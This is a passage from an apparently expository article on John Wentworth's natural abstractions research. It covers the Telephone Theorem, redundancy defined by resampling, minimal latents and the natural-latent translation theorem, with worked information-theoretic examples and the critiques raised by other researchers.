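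If no information is lost between two neighbouring layers, their posteriors are equal with probability 1. Wentworth calls such an equality, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), a deterministic constraint. The September update summarises the theorem as all information being "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run".

### Two bits, one of them unreliable

A chain whose state is two bits, both random at the start, illustrates the theorem. Each step copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit has its starting value with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches one half as n grows.

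| Steps | Probability that the second bit has its starting value | Information about the start, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 1.01 |

The first step loses 0.47 bits and the eleventh loses 0.003. In the limit, exactly one bit of information remains, which is the value of the first bit.

An observer at step ten is certain of the first bit's starting value and assigns a probability of 55.4% that the second bit started with its present value. At step eleven, the second probability falls to 54.3%. The posteriors at neighbouring steps are never exactly equal, but they get closer with each step, and in the limit they depend only on the first bit. So the deterministic constraint may hold only in the limit.

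Information can survive even if no step passes anything on exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, and then does the same with each new piece. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The typical error along a single line of copies reaches 10σ after a hundred rounds and keeps growing. But after n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and the typical error in their average length is only σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. The average still shifts each round, but by less and less. Information about the original length survives because so many strings contain some of it. Wentworth later turned this idea into a separate definition based on redundancy.

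### Is the surviving summary small?

The theorem doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. If every step copied a million bits perfectly, the theorem would still hold and the summary would be a million bits long. Wentworth had written that abstractability was "now basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that low dimension was what the claim was about.

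Wentworth largely conceded the point in his reply, writing that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. His intuitions from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints would give low-dimensional summaries, but he now thought this was arguably false in general.

Even for the gas, the energy, number and volume stand out only if small random disturbances enter along the way, from quantum effects or from outside the box, and chaos magnifies them. If M₀, M₁ and so on are the exact states of balls that obey Newton's laws, each state determines all the others, so no information is lost and the summary is the entire state. Limited measurement precision also hides the details, but a series of rounded measurements need not form a Markov chain, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that case.

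The theorem also doesn't pick out individual concepts. Its summary is a list of probabilities for every possible starting state, and any relabelling that keeps the same information works equally well. For the gas, the total energy and the number of balls contain the same information as the total energy and the energy per ball, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the mathematics defines all the surviving information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. They also found no theorem showing that different minds would learn the same concepts.

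In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, one reader gave an "uncharitable summary" of the result: to predict M₀ we need only our posterior for M₀, and we can't keep losing information for ever. The reader found this close to a tautology, though the proof wasn't obvious. According to the reader, Wentworth seemed to want to replace the posteriors with recognisable quantities, such as temperature or the length of a message, but there was no general method for finding them.

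The same reader noticed that the theorem holds M₀ fixed and varies only the layer used to predict it. A concept such as "tree" should instead summarise a nearby object in a way that helps predict many different things far away. The theorem doesn't show that one summary of the object would work for all of them.

### How far is far away?

The theorem describes an infinite limit, but people use most of their concepts at modest distances. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's gear example, the speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would wash out information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. The rotation will also be irrelevant in the far future, by the heat death of the universe. If we kept only the information that survives in the limit, we would lose the concept of a rotating gear.

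We can reproduce this by adding a third bit to the chain, one that flips with probability 0.001 per step. After ten steps, 0.92 bits of information about its starting value remain, and after a thousand steps only 0.01. Anyone ten steps away has good reason to track this bit and almost none to track the second bit, even though both are equally irrelevant in the limit.

Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend gradually into one another. In the three-bit chain they are fairly separate, because one bit flips a hundred times as often as the other. If many bits flipped at rates in between, the information would fade gradually, with no obvious point at which to call a fact irrelevant. We can't tell from the theorem which case the real world resembles.

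Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism and replied that finite approximations had been a major focus of his work for the past couple of months. He said they were also a reason he had kept his proofs informal. He knew the final theory would have to handle finite distances but didn't yet know how, and he saw little point in making the wrong version rigorous.

The answer also depends on how we draw the layers. Successive snapshots of a gas in a well-insulated box preserve its energy, but larger and larger shells outside the box may contain almost no information about that energy. The theorem applies to any nested sequence of Markov blankets and doesn't specify which one to use. Wentworth's later definition based on redundancy doesn't need such a sequence, though it still depends on how we divide the world into variables.

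### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois episode

Wentworth also used an older theorem from statistics to try to work out what the fine details of a system look like once we know the summary. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a set of samples, we need only the samples' own mean and variance, however many samples there are. A summary that keeps everything relevant to an estimate is called a sufficient statistic.

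The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem identifies when a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists for any number of independent samples from the same distribution. This happens exactly when the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which means that we can write it in the form

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ)) · Π h(Xᵢ)

Here Θ stands for the unknown parameters, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The samples affect the estimate only through the sum of the g(Xᵢ). For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²), so we need only the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares. The theorem also requires the summary to be reasonably smooth. Otherwise we could pack any number of samples into the digits of a single number, as a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out.

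Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the theorem to variables that differ from one another and interact, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise everything in the variables that is relevant to Θ, and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, then fewer than k²D variables can depart from the exponential form. For a network wired like a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a summary of three numbers would allow fewer than 108 exceptions, even among a billion variables.

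Wentworth hoped to apply this to natural abstractions. Physicists already do something similar with gases. Given the average energy, they describe the molecules' states with the maximum-entropy distribution, the most uncertain distribution consistent with that average. This distribution has the exponential form. If abstractions in general worked like this, we could represent them with a few functions and coefficients instead of an impossibly large table.

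*Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) gives two partial arguments that they do. One, which builds on the Telephone Theorem, is that uncertainty about M₀ tends to grow from layer to layer, so the posterior should approach the greatest uncertainty that the conserved quantities allow. Wentworth called this argument handwavy, but he had checked that the result held in small systems.

The other argument uses resampling, a process that repeatedly redraws each variable at random given all the others, which wipes out any information that isn't redundant. To apply the generalised theorem, Wentworth needed the distribution of the final state, given the initial one, to split into the same local pieces as the original system. The post states this without proof. He later announced a proof, but then told Chan, Lang and Jenner that it didn't work. By then he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement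 was wrong.

Even a correct proof would have left a large gap, because it would not have explained why small sufficient statistics are so common in the world. The generalised theorem assumes that one exists and derives the consequences, and the Telephone Theorem does not explain why they are common either.

Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and he proposed a possible replacement. The natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell defined in 2025 don't require any notion of distance.

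## Can a concept be defined by redundancy?

The Telephone Theorem needs a sequence of layers, and different layers can give different summaries. To avoid using layers, Wentworth proposed defining abstractions by redundancy in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). Information that travels a long way passes through many places, so we should be able to recover it from many places. The definition needs only a set of variables and their joint distribution, not the distances between them.

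His main example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Every patch of metal turns with the rest, so we can take any patch, average the motion of its atoms around the gear's centre, and estimate how fast the whole gear is turning. Once we know that speed, we can predict the average motion of every other patch. The jiggling of a single atom gives almost no information about atoms on the far side.

The patches must be large enough for the atoms' thermal motion to average out. Wentworth imagines about a hundred atoms in each, but at room temperature an iron atom jiggles at roughly 200 metres per second in any given direction. The average velocity of a hundred atoms would be off by about 20 metres per second, which is faster than the rims of many gears move. A speck of steel a tenth of a millimetre across contains enough atoms to make the error negligible.

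### Redraw, repeat, compare

Wentworth defines redundant information by a procedure called resampling:

1. Start with variables X1, …, XN, their joint distribution, and one set of values drawn from it, called X⁰.
2. Pick a variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat step 2 for a very long time, and call the final values X∞.
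4. Measure I(X⁰; X∞), the information that the final values still give about the initial ones.

Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people, and we discard one genome and redraw it based on the others. We can restore it wherever all the others agree. Where 10% of the others have a mutation, the new genome will have it with a probability of about 10%, whatever the old one had. Repeated redraws erase individual differences and leave what people's genomes have in common.

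Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, although they often redraw the variables in a fixed order. They use it to draw samples from complicated distributions, so they want the starting values to stop affecting the results as soon as possible. Wentworth wants to know which facts about the starting values are preserved however many times the variables are redrawn.

### A shared bit and an exclusive-or

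Suppose each of three variables consists of two random bits, one that is the same in all three and one that is private. The system then contains four bits of information. If we redraw a variable given the other two, its shared bit stays the same, but its private bit is chosen at random again. After we have redrawn all three variables, only the shared bit remains from the original four.

Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and X3 is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Any two of the variables determine the third, so whichever one we discard, the redraw always restores its old value. The system's two bits of information therefore both survive, even though no two of the variables share any information.

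The second case shows that "we can get it from many places" has two meanings. A quantity is strongly redundant if we can work it out from each variable alone, and weakly redundant if we can work it out from all the variables but one, whichever one we leave out.

| System | Total information | Weakly redundant | Strongly redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared bit and three private bits | 4 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
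| Exclusive-or | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In a finite system, resampling preserves exactly the weakly redundant information. Each redraw changes at most one variable, so it can't change a quantity that the other variables determine. If they don't determine a quantity, some redraw can change it.

Weak redundancy can be very easy to satisfy. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine a system in which every variable has exactly one copy. All the information then survives when variables are resampled one at a time, though each fact appears in only two places. Resampling several variables at once would remove such facts, but they knew of no principled way to choose how many to resample.

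### Noise and the order of limits

Exact redundancy is fragile. Suppose X1 is a coin flip and X2 is a written record of it. If the record is always right, the result of the flip survives any number of redraws. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, the pair starts with 1.469 bits of information, of which 0.531 bits remain after we redraw each variable once and 0.013 bits after five such rounds. With more rounds the remaining information approaches zero, as it does in any finite system where every combination of values is possible, including the two flips from the bag of coins.

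Large systems lose information much more slowly. Wentworth considers a stick and N separate measurements of its length, each with a typical error of σ. Each round redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the new length. The average of the measurements drifts by about σ√(2/N) per round, or σ√(2T/N) over T rounds. With 10,000 measurements, the drift is a tenth of σ after 50 rounds and reaches σ after 5,000.

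So whether the length survives depends on whether we let the number of variables or the number of rounds grow faster. Wentworth acknowledged this and left it for a mathematician to resolve. Later work avoids the problem by redrawing each variable only once and bounding the error. Leon Lang commented that in an infinite system the surviving information may be infinite, in which case we shouldn't expect a small summary.

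### Does redundancy include information at a distance?

Let F be a variable that contains everything that resampling preserves. Wentworth argued that F includes every summary the Telephone Theorem could give. In any infinite sequence of layers that don't overlap, information that reaches arbitrarily far must be available from each of the distant layers. Resampling one variable changes at most one layer, and the others still determine the information, so resampling preserves it. The summary for any choice of layers is therefore a function of the same F.

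*Abstractions as Redundant Information* also makes a stronger claim, that distant parts of the system are independent once we know F. In a gear, for example, the rattling of distant patches would be independent given the overall rotation. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because F may contain more than the summary for a particular sequence of layers, and extra information can create dependence as well as remove it. In the exclusive-or example, X1 and X2 are independent until we learn X3. To fill the gap, Wentworth relied on the claim that resampling preserves the system's local structure, but the proof of that claim later failed.

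### The smallest latent that mediates

In December 2022 Wentworth started instead from the mind that uses the concept. Someone who thinks of trees as examples of one kind has a latent, the general facts about trees, that mediates between individual trees. Many other latents also mediate, including a useless one that lists every fact about every tree. Wentworth proposed to use the smallest. A minimal latent Λ* mediates between the variables, and any other latent Λ that mediates between them contains all the information about them that Λ* does:

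Λ* → Λ → X

With two variables, X1 and X2 are each a latent that mediates. Any information Λ* contains about the pair must therefore be available from X1 alone and from X2 alone. With N variables, any N − 1 of them mediate, because only one variable is still uncertain once we know their values. The information in Λ* must therefore be available from every set of N − 1 variables, so Λ* is weakly redundant.

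We can also show that, in a finite system, every mediating latent Λ determines all the weakly redundant information. Because the variables are independent given Λ, we can move between any two states compatible with the value of Λ by changing one variable at a time. None of these changes affects a weakly redundant quantity, so Λ determines the value of every such quantity.

A minimal latent therefore exists exactly when the weakly redundant information is enough to make the variables independent, and the latent is then that information. Wentworth reached the same condition and cites his earlier post *A Correspondence Theorem* for a fuller proof. In the first of the three-variable examples, the minimal latent is the shared bit. In the exclusive-or example, it is the entire state, so it doesn't summarise the variables. The two flips from the bag of coins have no minimal latent, because they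 have no redundant information but still depend on each other.

Trees don't quite meet the condition either, because two oaks have more in common than the general facts about trees can explain. For infinite collections, Wentworth therefore required only that, given the latent, any finite group of variables be nearly independent of all but finitely many others. The variables outside any finite group then count as a mediating latent themselves, so the minimal latent must be recoverable from them. He argued that such a latent exists if each variable interacts directly with only a limited number of neighbours. He expected this to hold more generally but had no proof.

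Wentworth considered the convergence of the three definitions among his main mathematical evidence. But when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the work in 2023, the links between the definitions had only been sketched. Nobody had precisely defined X∞ for infinite systems, fully proved that distant summaries and minimal latents are functions of redundant information, or shown that minimal latents exist in a wide range of realistic settings. The definitions are also less independent than they look, since each argument depends on information that remains when a variable is lost. Wentworth and Lorell later combined mediation and redundancy in the definition of natural latents.

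### How much of a dog do you need to see?

Everyday concepts seem to fall between weak and strong redundancy. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that a single atom could belong equally well to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "dog" isn't strongly redundant across atoms. Wentworth agreed but said weak redundancy is too loose a condition, since we could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog.

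Larger pieces sometimes help. We learn little about a coin's bias from one flip, but if we split a thousand flips into two halves, we can estimate the bias well from either half. A piece of a dog would also be enough if it were large enough to include the dog's DNA. But the commenter described a tiny machine in which every atom has a function, and we can't tell what the whole machine is doing from any small piece of it. For example, the position of one arm might be compatible with either gathering resources or travelling.

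Wentworth suggested an intermediate condition, that most random samples of 2% of the atoms should be enough to recognise the dog. He hoped to show that any concept that meets this condition makes the atoms nearly independent in some useful sense. But we can hide information, as in the exclusive-or example, so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. Wentworth thought this would require variables with an enormous amount of entropy, so a reasonable limit on their size might rule it out. However, Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing method does the same with a million variables of only 20 bits each, so the limit would have to be very strict to help.

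### Why not use an existing theory of redundancy?

Information theorists already had a framework for redundancy, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that several sources provide about a target. With two sources there are four parts: redundant information, which either source provides alone; information unique to the first source; information unique to the second; and synergy, which only the two together provide. In the exclusive-or example, the only information X1 and X2 provide about X3 is one bit of synergy.

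The ordinary mutual informations give three equations for these four parts, so one part needs its own definition. With three sources, there are seven equations for 18 parts. Williams and Beer, who introduced the framework, proposed a measure of redundancy, but it doesn't distinguish between sources that provide the same information and sources that provide the same amount of information. If the target is a pair of independent bits and each source reveals a different one, the measure gives one full bit of redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Information*, argued that failing to distinguish the two cases doesn't alone count against the measure, but agreed that its values are too large.

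No measure can satisfy everything that people have wanted from one. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that three properties of ordinary information can't all hold for the parts:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- The parts obey a chain rule, so the redundant information about a pair is the redundant information about its first member plus that about the second, given the first.

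The exclusive-or is enough to show the conflict. Let the sources be independent fair bits A and B, let C be their exclusive-or, and let the target be the pair A and C. If we start with A, source B provides no information about it, so there is no redundancy. Once we know A, source A provides no more information about C, so the total redundancy is zero. If we start with C, neither source alone provides any information about it. Once we know C, either source determines A, so the total is one bit. The total therefore depends on the order in which we take the target's members.

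Another conflict arises if we require that two independent sources have no redundant information about the pair they form. *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (2017) identifies this requirement as the main cause of the contradiction. When the target consists of all three exclusive-or variables, the decomposition has three parts of one bit each, but the system contains only two bits. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) replaces the three parts with a single symmetric one. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that such overcounting is a general problem and concludes that one of the framework's basic axioms must change.

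Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he didn't find the framework useful because it deals with small systems. He expected redundancy to have the properties he wanted only in the limit of many variables. But size alone doesn't remove the conflict over the chain rule, because we could give a million sources a copy of A and another million a copy of B and repeat the calculation. Resampling avoids the conflict because it has no separate target and doesn't try to divide information into parts. However, it can't distinguish a bit copied everywhere from an exclusive-or.

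Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a result of Wentworth's on redundancy about a target that doesn't depend on any of the disputed axioms. If we remove n variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target Y, the losses can't add up to more than Y's entropy, H(Y). At least one step must therefore lose no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, this bound is 0.01 bits. Just before such a step, dropping any one of the remaining variables would lose no more than H(Y)/n. Wentworth hypothesizes that interesting abstractions are found at these points. The result doesn't guarantee that any information is left by then. If one variable determines Y and the rest are noise, the first removal loses all the information about Y.

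## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to be expressible in another's?

By 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had combined mediation and redundancy in one definition. In September 2025, they published a proof that any concept satisfying both conditions can be expressed in the terms of another agent who makes the same predictions, as long as that agent's own latents mediate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

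### Two conditions on one latent

As before, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, such as two chunks of a gas or two batches of coin flips. Alice explains the observables with a latent Λᴬ and Bob with a latent Λᴮ, which may combine everything unobserved in his model. Both latents mediate between X1 and X2. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that hers is a function of his.

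A latent Λ mediates if the observables are independent given Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ), or equivalently I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

A variable Λ′ is redundant if each observable alone determines it:

Λ′ = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2), or equivalently H(Λ′|X1) = H(Λ′|X2) = 0

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In the approximate version, the mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ) and the redundancy errors are the two conditional entropies, all measured in bits.

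In the bag of coins, the coin's identity mediates exactly between flips. But it is a poor natural latent over two single flips, because one flip leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. With two batches of nine flips, either batch nearly always identifies the coin, and each redundancy error falls to about 0.005 bits.

The standard physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Someone can estimate its pressure and temperature precisely from either of two well-separated chunks, and given those two numbers, the chunks' microscopic details are almost independent. In an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell varied this example to show that each condition can hold without the other. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is redundant, but it contains too little information to mediate. One chunk's complete microscopic state does mediate, but nobody could recover that much detail from the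 other chunk.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. The 2024 forum post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can travel between the ends only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

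The exact version has a short proof. For any value λ of the mediator Λ and any value a of the redundant variable Λ′, let p be the probability that Λ′ = a given Λ = λ.

1. Λ′ equals both f₁(X1) and f₂(X2), so given λ, each of these equals a with probability p.
2. X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so f₁(X1) and f₂(X2) both equal a with probability p × p = p².
3. But f₁(X1) and f₂(X2) are always equal, so they both equal a with probability p.
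4. Therefore p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.

Once we know λ, each possible value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible. So Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The proof also gives Bob a way to translate. He takes the current value of his own latent, uses his model to generate an X1 compatible with it, and applies f₁, Alice's function for computing her concept from X1. Every X1 he might generate gives the same answer. He doesn't need the rest of Alice's model.

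### The same theorem with errors

Real concepts rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if a small error could ruin it. It can't, because the errors simply add:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

We can prove this by asking how much X1 would tell someone who already knows Λ:

1. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ consists of the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).
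2. The part that would remain is at most H(Λ′|X1), since knowing Λ as well can't increase the average uncertainty.
3. For the other part, X1 shares at least as much information with Λ′ and X2 together as with Λ′ alone. So I(Λ′;X1|Λ) is at most I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ), which equals I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).
4. The last term is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X2), because X1 can't remove more uncertainty than there is. That in turn is at most H(Λ′|X2).

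Adding the pieces gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell derive this result with diagrams. In the first diagram, Λ points to X1 and X2, and the error is the mediation error. They then attach one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2. Attaching a copy of a variable Y to X adds at most H(Y|X) to the error, which they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Removing X1 and X2 leaves two copies of Λ′ connected only through Λ. Two copies of the same variable can be independent given Λ only if Λ determines that variable, and the error of this last diagram is exactly H(Λ′|Λ).

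If there are more than two observables, the argument still needs only two of them. It works for any pair in which the latent mediates between the two observables and each one determines Λ′.

We can apply the bound to the bag of coins with one flip per observable. If Bob uses the first flip as his latent, he has a perfect mediator, and the bound on his uncertainty about Alice's coin is 0.469 + 0.469 = 0.938 bits, while his actual uncertainty is 0.469 bits. If he uses the hidden switch instead, the mediation error of 0.64 bits raises the bound to 1.58 bits. The coin has only one bit of entropy, so this bound guarantees nothing, and the switch in fact gives no information about the coin. With two batches of nine flips, any perfect mediator leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

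*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* left open whether low conditional entropy means that some function of Λ equals Λ′ with high probability. It does for discrete variables. If H(Λ′|Λ) is ε bits, a standard inequality implies that guessing the most likely value of Λ′ given Λ will be wrong at most ε/2 of the time. For example, at 0.01 bits, at most one guess in 200 will be wrong.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

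Suppose Λ is a natural latent and Λ″ is any other mediator. Because Λ is redundant, the theorem implies that Λ″ determines Λ. So Λ is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of Λ's information. Wentworth used this property to define a minimal latent in 2022.

Now let Λ′ be any redundant variable. Λ mediates, so it determines Λ′. A natural latent is therefore also the largest redundant variable, in the sense that it determines all the others. For the two chunks of gas, anything we can learn from either chunk alone, such as whether the temperature is above 50°C, must be a function of the pressure and temperature.

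If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable with different names for its values. In the approximate case, the entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is at most his mediation error plus her two redundancy errors, and the same bound holds with Alice and Bob swapped.

Uniqueness alone requires less than this. The forum post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as one that every other mediator approximately determines. Two minimal mediators must therefore approximately determine each other, because the definition of each applies to the other. Alice can't easily check whether a latent meets this definition, because it refers to every latent that anyone might use, but she can check redundancy within her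 own model by calculating two conditional entropies.

### The translation theorem

The main theorem applies when the agents agree on the distribution of X1 and X2 and both latents mediate. Alice can then be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, for every latent Bob might use, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

One direction is the result about the smallest mediator. If Λᴬ is natural, every mediator determines it, and Bob's latent is a mediator.

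For the converse, if the guarantee holds for every possible Bob, it holds for a Bob who uses X1 as his latent, since X1 trivially mediates. X1 must therefore determine Λᴬ. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine Λᴬ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The converse also holds approximately. If Alice can guarantee that any perfect mediator leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent, then each of her redundancy errors is at most ε. In the other direction, redundancy errors of ε each guarantee a translation to within 2ε bits.

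The theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates, and we can't derive this from the guarantee that Bob can translate it. If her latent always had the value 7, it would be a function of any latent Bob could have, so he could translate it, but it would explain nothing. The proof that Bob can translate doesn't use Alice's mediation, so any redundant variable is guaranteed a translation, including whether the gas is above 50°C. Mediation adds the requirement that the concept account for everything the two observables have in common, which a constant can do only if they have nothing in common.

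The converse is a worst-case result because it depends on a Bob whose only "concept" is a complete record of one observable, and few minds would work that way. If Alice knew that Bob also thought in terms of coins with biases, her concept of the coin could translate perfectly even if the observables were just two single flips, where that concept is far from natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that natural latents are the most general solution "absent further constraints". How much this matters depends on whether anyone can justify such constraints for unfamiliar minds.

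The guarantee may hold in only one direction. For example, Alice's latent might be a gas's pressure and temperature, and Bob's might be the same two quantities together with the result of an unrelated die roll. Bob's latent still mediates, and it determines Alice's, but hers doesn't determine the die roll. The theorem also doesn't show that the translation is simple, or that Bob has a separate variable that matches hers. If his latent is a complete record of X1, her concept is a function of it only in the sense that he could work it out from that record.

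Wentworth and Lorell suggest two uses for the result. First, people who want to communicate could choose words for parts of the world that have natural latents, although they would still have to work out which word refers to which latent. Second, a scientist who worries that a future theory will be unable to express today's concepts could check whether those concepts are natural latents over some pair of observables. If they are, they will be expressible in any later theory that makes the same predictions about those observables and fully explains the relationship between them. This guarantee covers only concepts that meet the conditions. The programmers of Arbital's diamond maximizer lacked it when the maximizer discovered protons.

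### Concepts that contain noise

H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) is defined only if Λᴬ and Λᴮ have a joint distribution. Alice's model determines how Λᴬ relates to X, and Bob's determines how Λᴮ relates to X, but neither determines how the two latents relate to each other.

If Λᴬ is exactly f₁(X1), this is no problem, because Bob can define the same function of X1 in his own model. If the redundancy holds only approximately, some ambiguity remains. But the bound depends only on how each latent relates to X, so it holds for every joint distribution that fits both models.

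In a version dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had used a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, rather than the deterministic one above. It requires only weak redundancy, meaning that leaving out any one observable loses no information about the latent, and it lets the latent contain irrelevant noise. One of their examples is a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033. This latent mediates between batches of flips as well as the bias alone does, and the flips give as much information about it as about the bias. But Bob can't work out the rainfall from his model of the coin.

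For stochastic latents, the guarantee is therefore weaker. Bob's latent contains all the information *about the observables* that Alice's does, but it may not determine hers. The proof also assumes that the two latents are independent given X. Without this assumption, three-way relationships are possible, as in the exclusive-or example. Alice can always satisfy it by replacing her latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given X.

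The September version avoids this assumption by requiring each observable to at least approximately determine the latent. This would be a serious restriction if many systems had only noisy natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any system with a stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one with comparable errors. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof, but one step was invalid. A new proof followed in August 2026.

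### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to Carol's coin, with all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely. X1 and X2 are her two batches of 1,000 flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch (heads or tails).

The bias mediates exactly, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. If we use the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem gives

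H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 0 + 0.058 + 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Wentworth and Lorell leave improving this to 0.058 bits as an exercise, which can be solved by keeping the two redundancy errors separate, since one of them is zero. The true value is about 0.041 bits. Someone who knows the exact bias can predict the median slightly better than someone who has to estimate the bias from a second batch of flips.

The median is a redundant variable, but it is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. If we learn only that most flips in the first batch were heads, the coin's probability of heads could still be 55% or 95%, so the first batch still gives a great deal of information about the second.

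### How precisely should Alice state the bias?

A natural latent for Carol's coin would have to include more about the bias than whether it is above or below one half. But it can't be the exact bias, because a finite number of flips can't determine the bias exactly. In a similar example, where a die is rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore describes the die's bias as a natural latent "to reasonable precision".

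To see how much precision is reasonable, suppose Alice divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal ranges, and her latent is the range that contains the bias. The errors for different numbers of ranges are roughly as follows.

| Alice's latent | Mediation error, in bits | Redundancy error for each batch, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 2 ranges contains the bias | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Which of 10 ranges contains the bias | 1.0 | 0.3 |
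| Which of 100 ranges contains the bias | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Exact share of heads in all 2,000 flips | 5.1 | 6.1 |

If the ranges are wide, we can nearly always identify the right one from either batch alone, but the batches still have a lot in common once we know it. If the ranges are narrow, the batches have little else in common once we know the right one, but we can't reliably identify it from either batch. No choice of width makes both errors very small.

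Longer batches don't remove the conflict. With a million flips in each batch, Alice could use about 316 ranges instead of ten, but the errors would stay about the same. They would be smaller relative to the information the batches share, which would rise from 3.9 bits to 8.9.

The guarantee is still useful for the ten-range latent, which has 3.3 bits of entropy, because any perfect mediator leaves at most about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about it. Bob's urn, in which he adds a ball of the same kind after each draw, is one such mediator. Nothing in the urn resembles a coin with a fixed bias, but after 1,000 draws the share of H balls leaves only 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Alice's range.

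Learning the proportion of heads in all 2,000 flips (the last row of the table) makes the two batches more dependent, even though that proportion is the best available estimate of the bias. The information they share rises from 3.9 bits to 5.1, because if we know the total number of heads and the number in the first batch, we can subtract to get the number in the second. Wentworth and Lorell use the same subtraction on the rolls of a die, and they regard it as the source of the subtlest mistakes people make with natural latents. An estimate of the bias has to leave out the last few digits, because those digits depend on accidents of the particular sample.

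The errors can be much smaller when the shared quantity has only a few possible values. In the two-bit chain, each step copies one bit exactly and flips the other with probability 0.1. Let X1 be the starting state and X2 the state ten steps later. The copied bit has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is about 0.008 bits, which is the information that the other bit's value in X1 still gives about its value in X2. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent whenever, over some period, one part of a chain's state almost never changes and another part is almost completely scrambled.

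### A thousand rolls or two halves?

How we divide the data into observables affects how much the theorem can prove. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each roll is a separate observable, the bias fails the strict redundancy condition badly, because a single roll gives little information about it. It comes much closer to satisfying weak redundancy, since any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000.

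But with weak redundancy, the proof needs a separate condition for each roll that might be missing, and adds up their errors. Wentworth and Lorell describe the resulting bound as "somewhat unimpressive", since it grows with the number of observables. They suggest grouping the rolls into two halves, so that the proof needs only two redundancy conditions.

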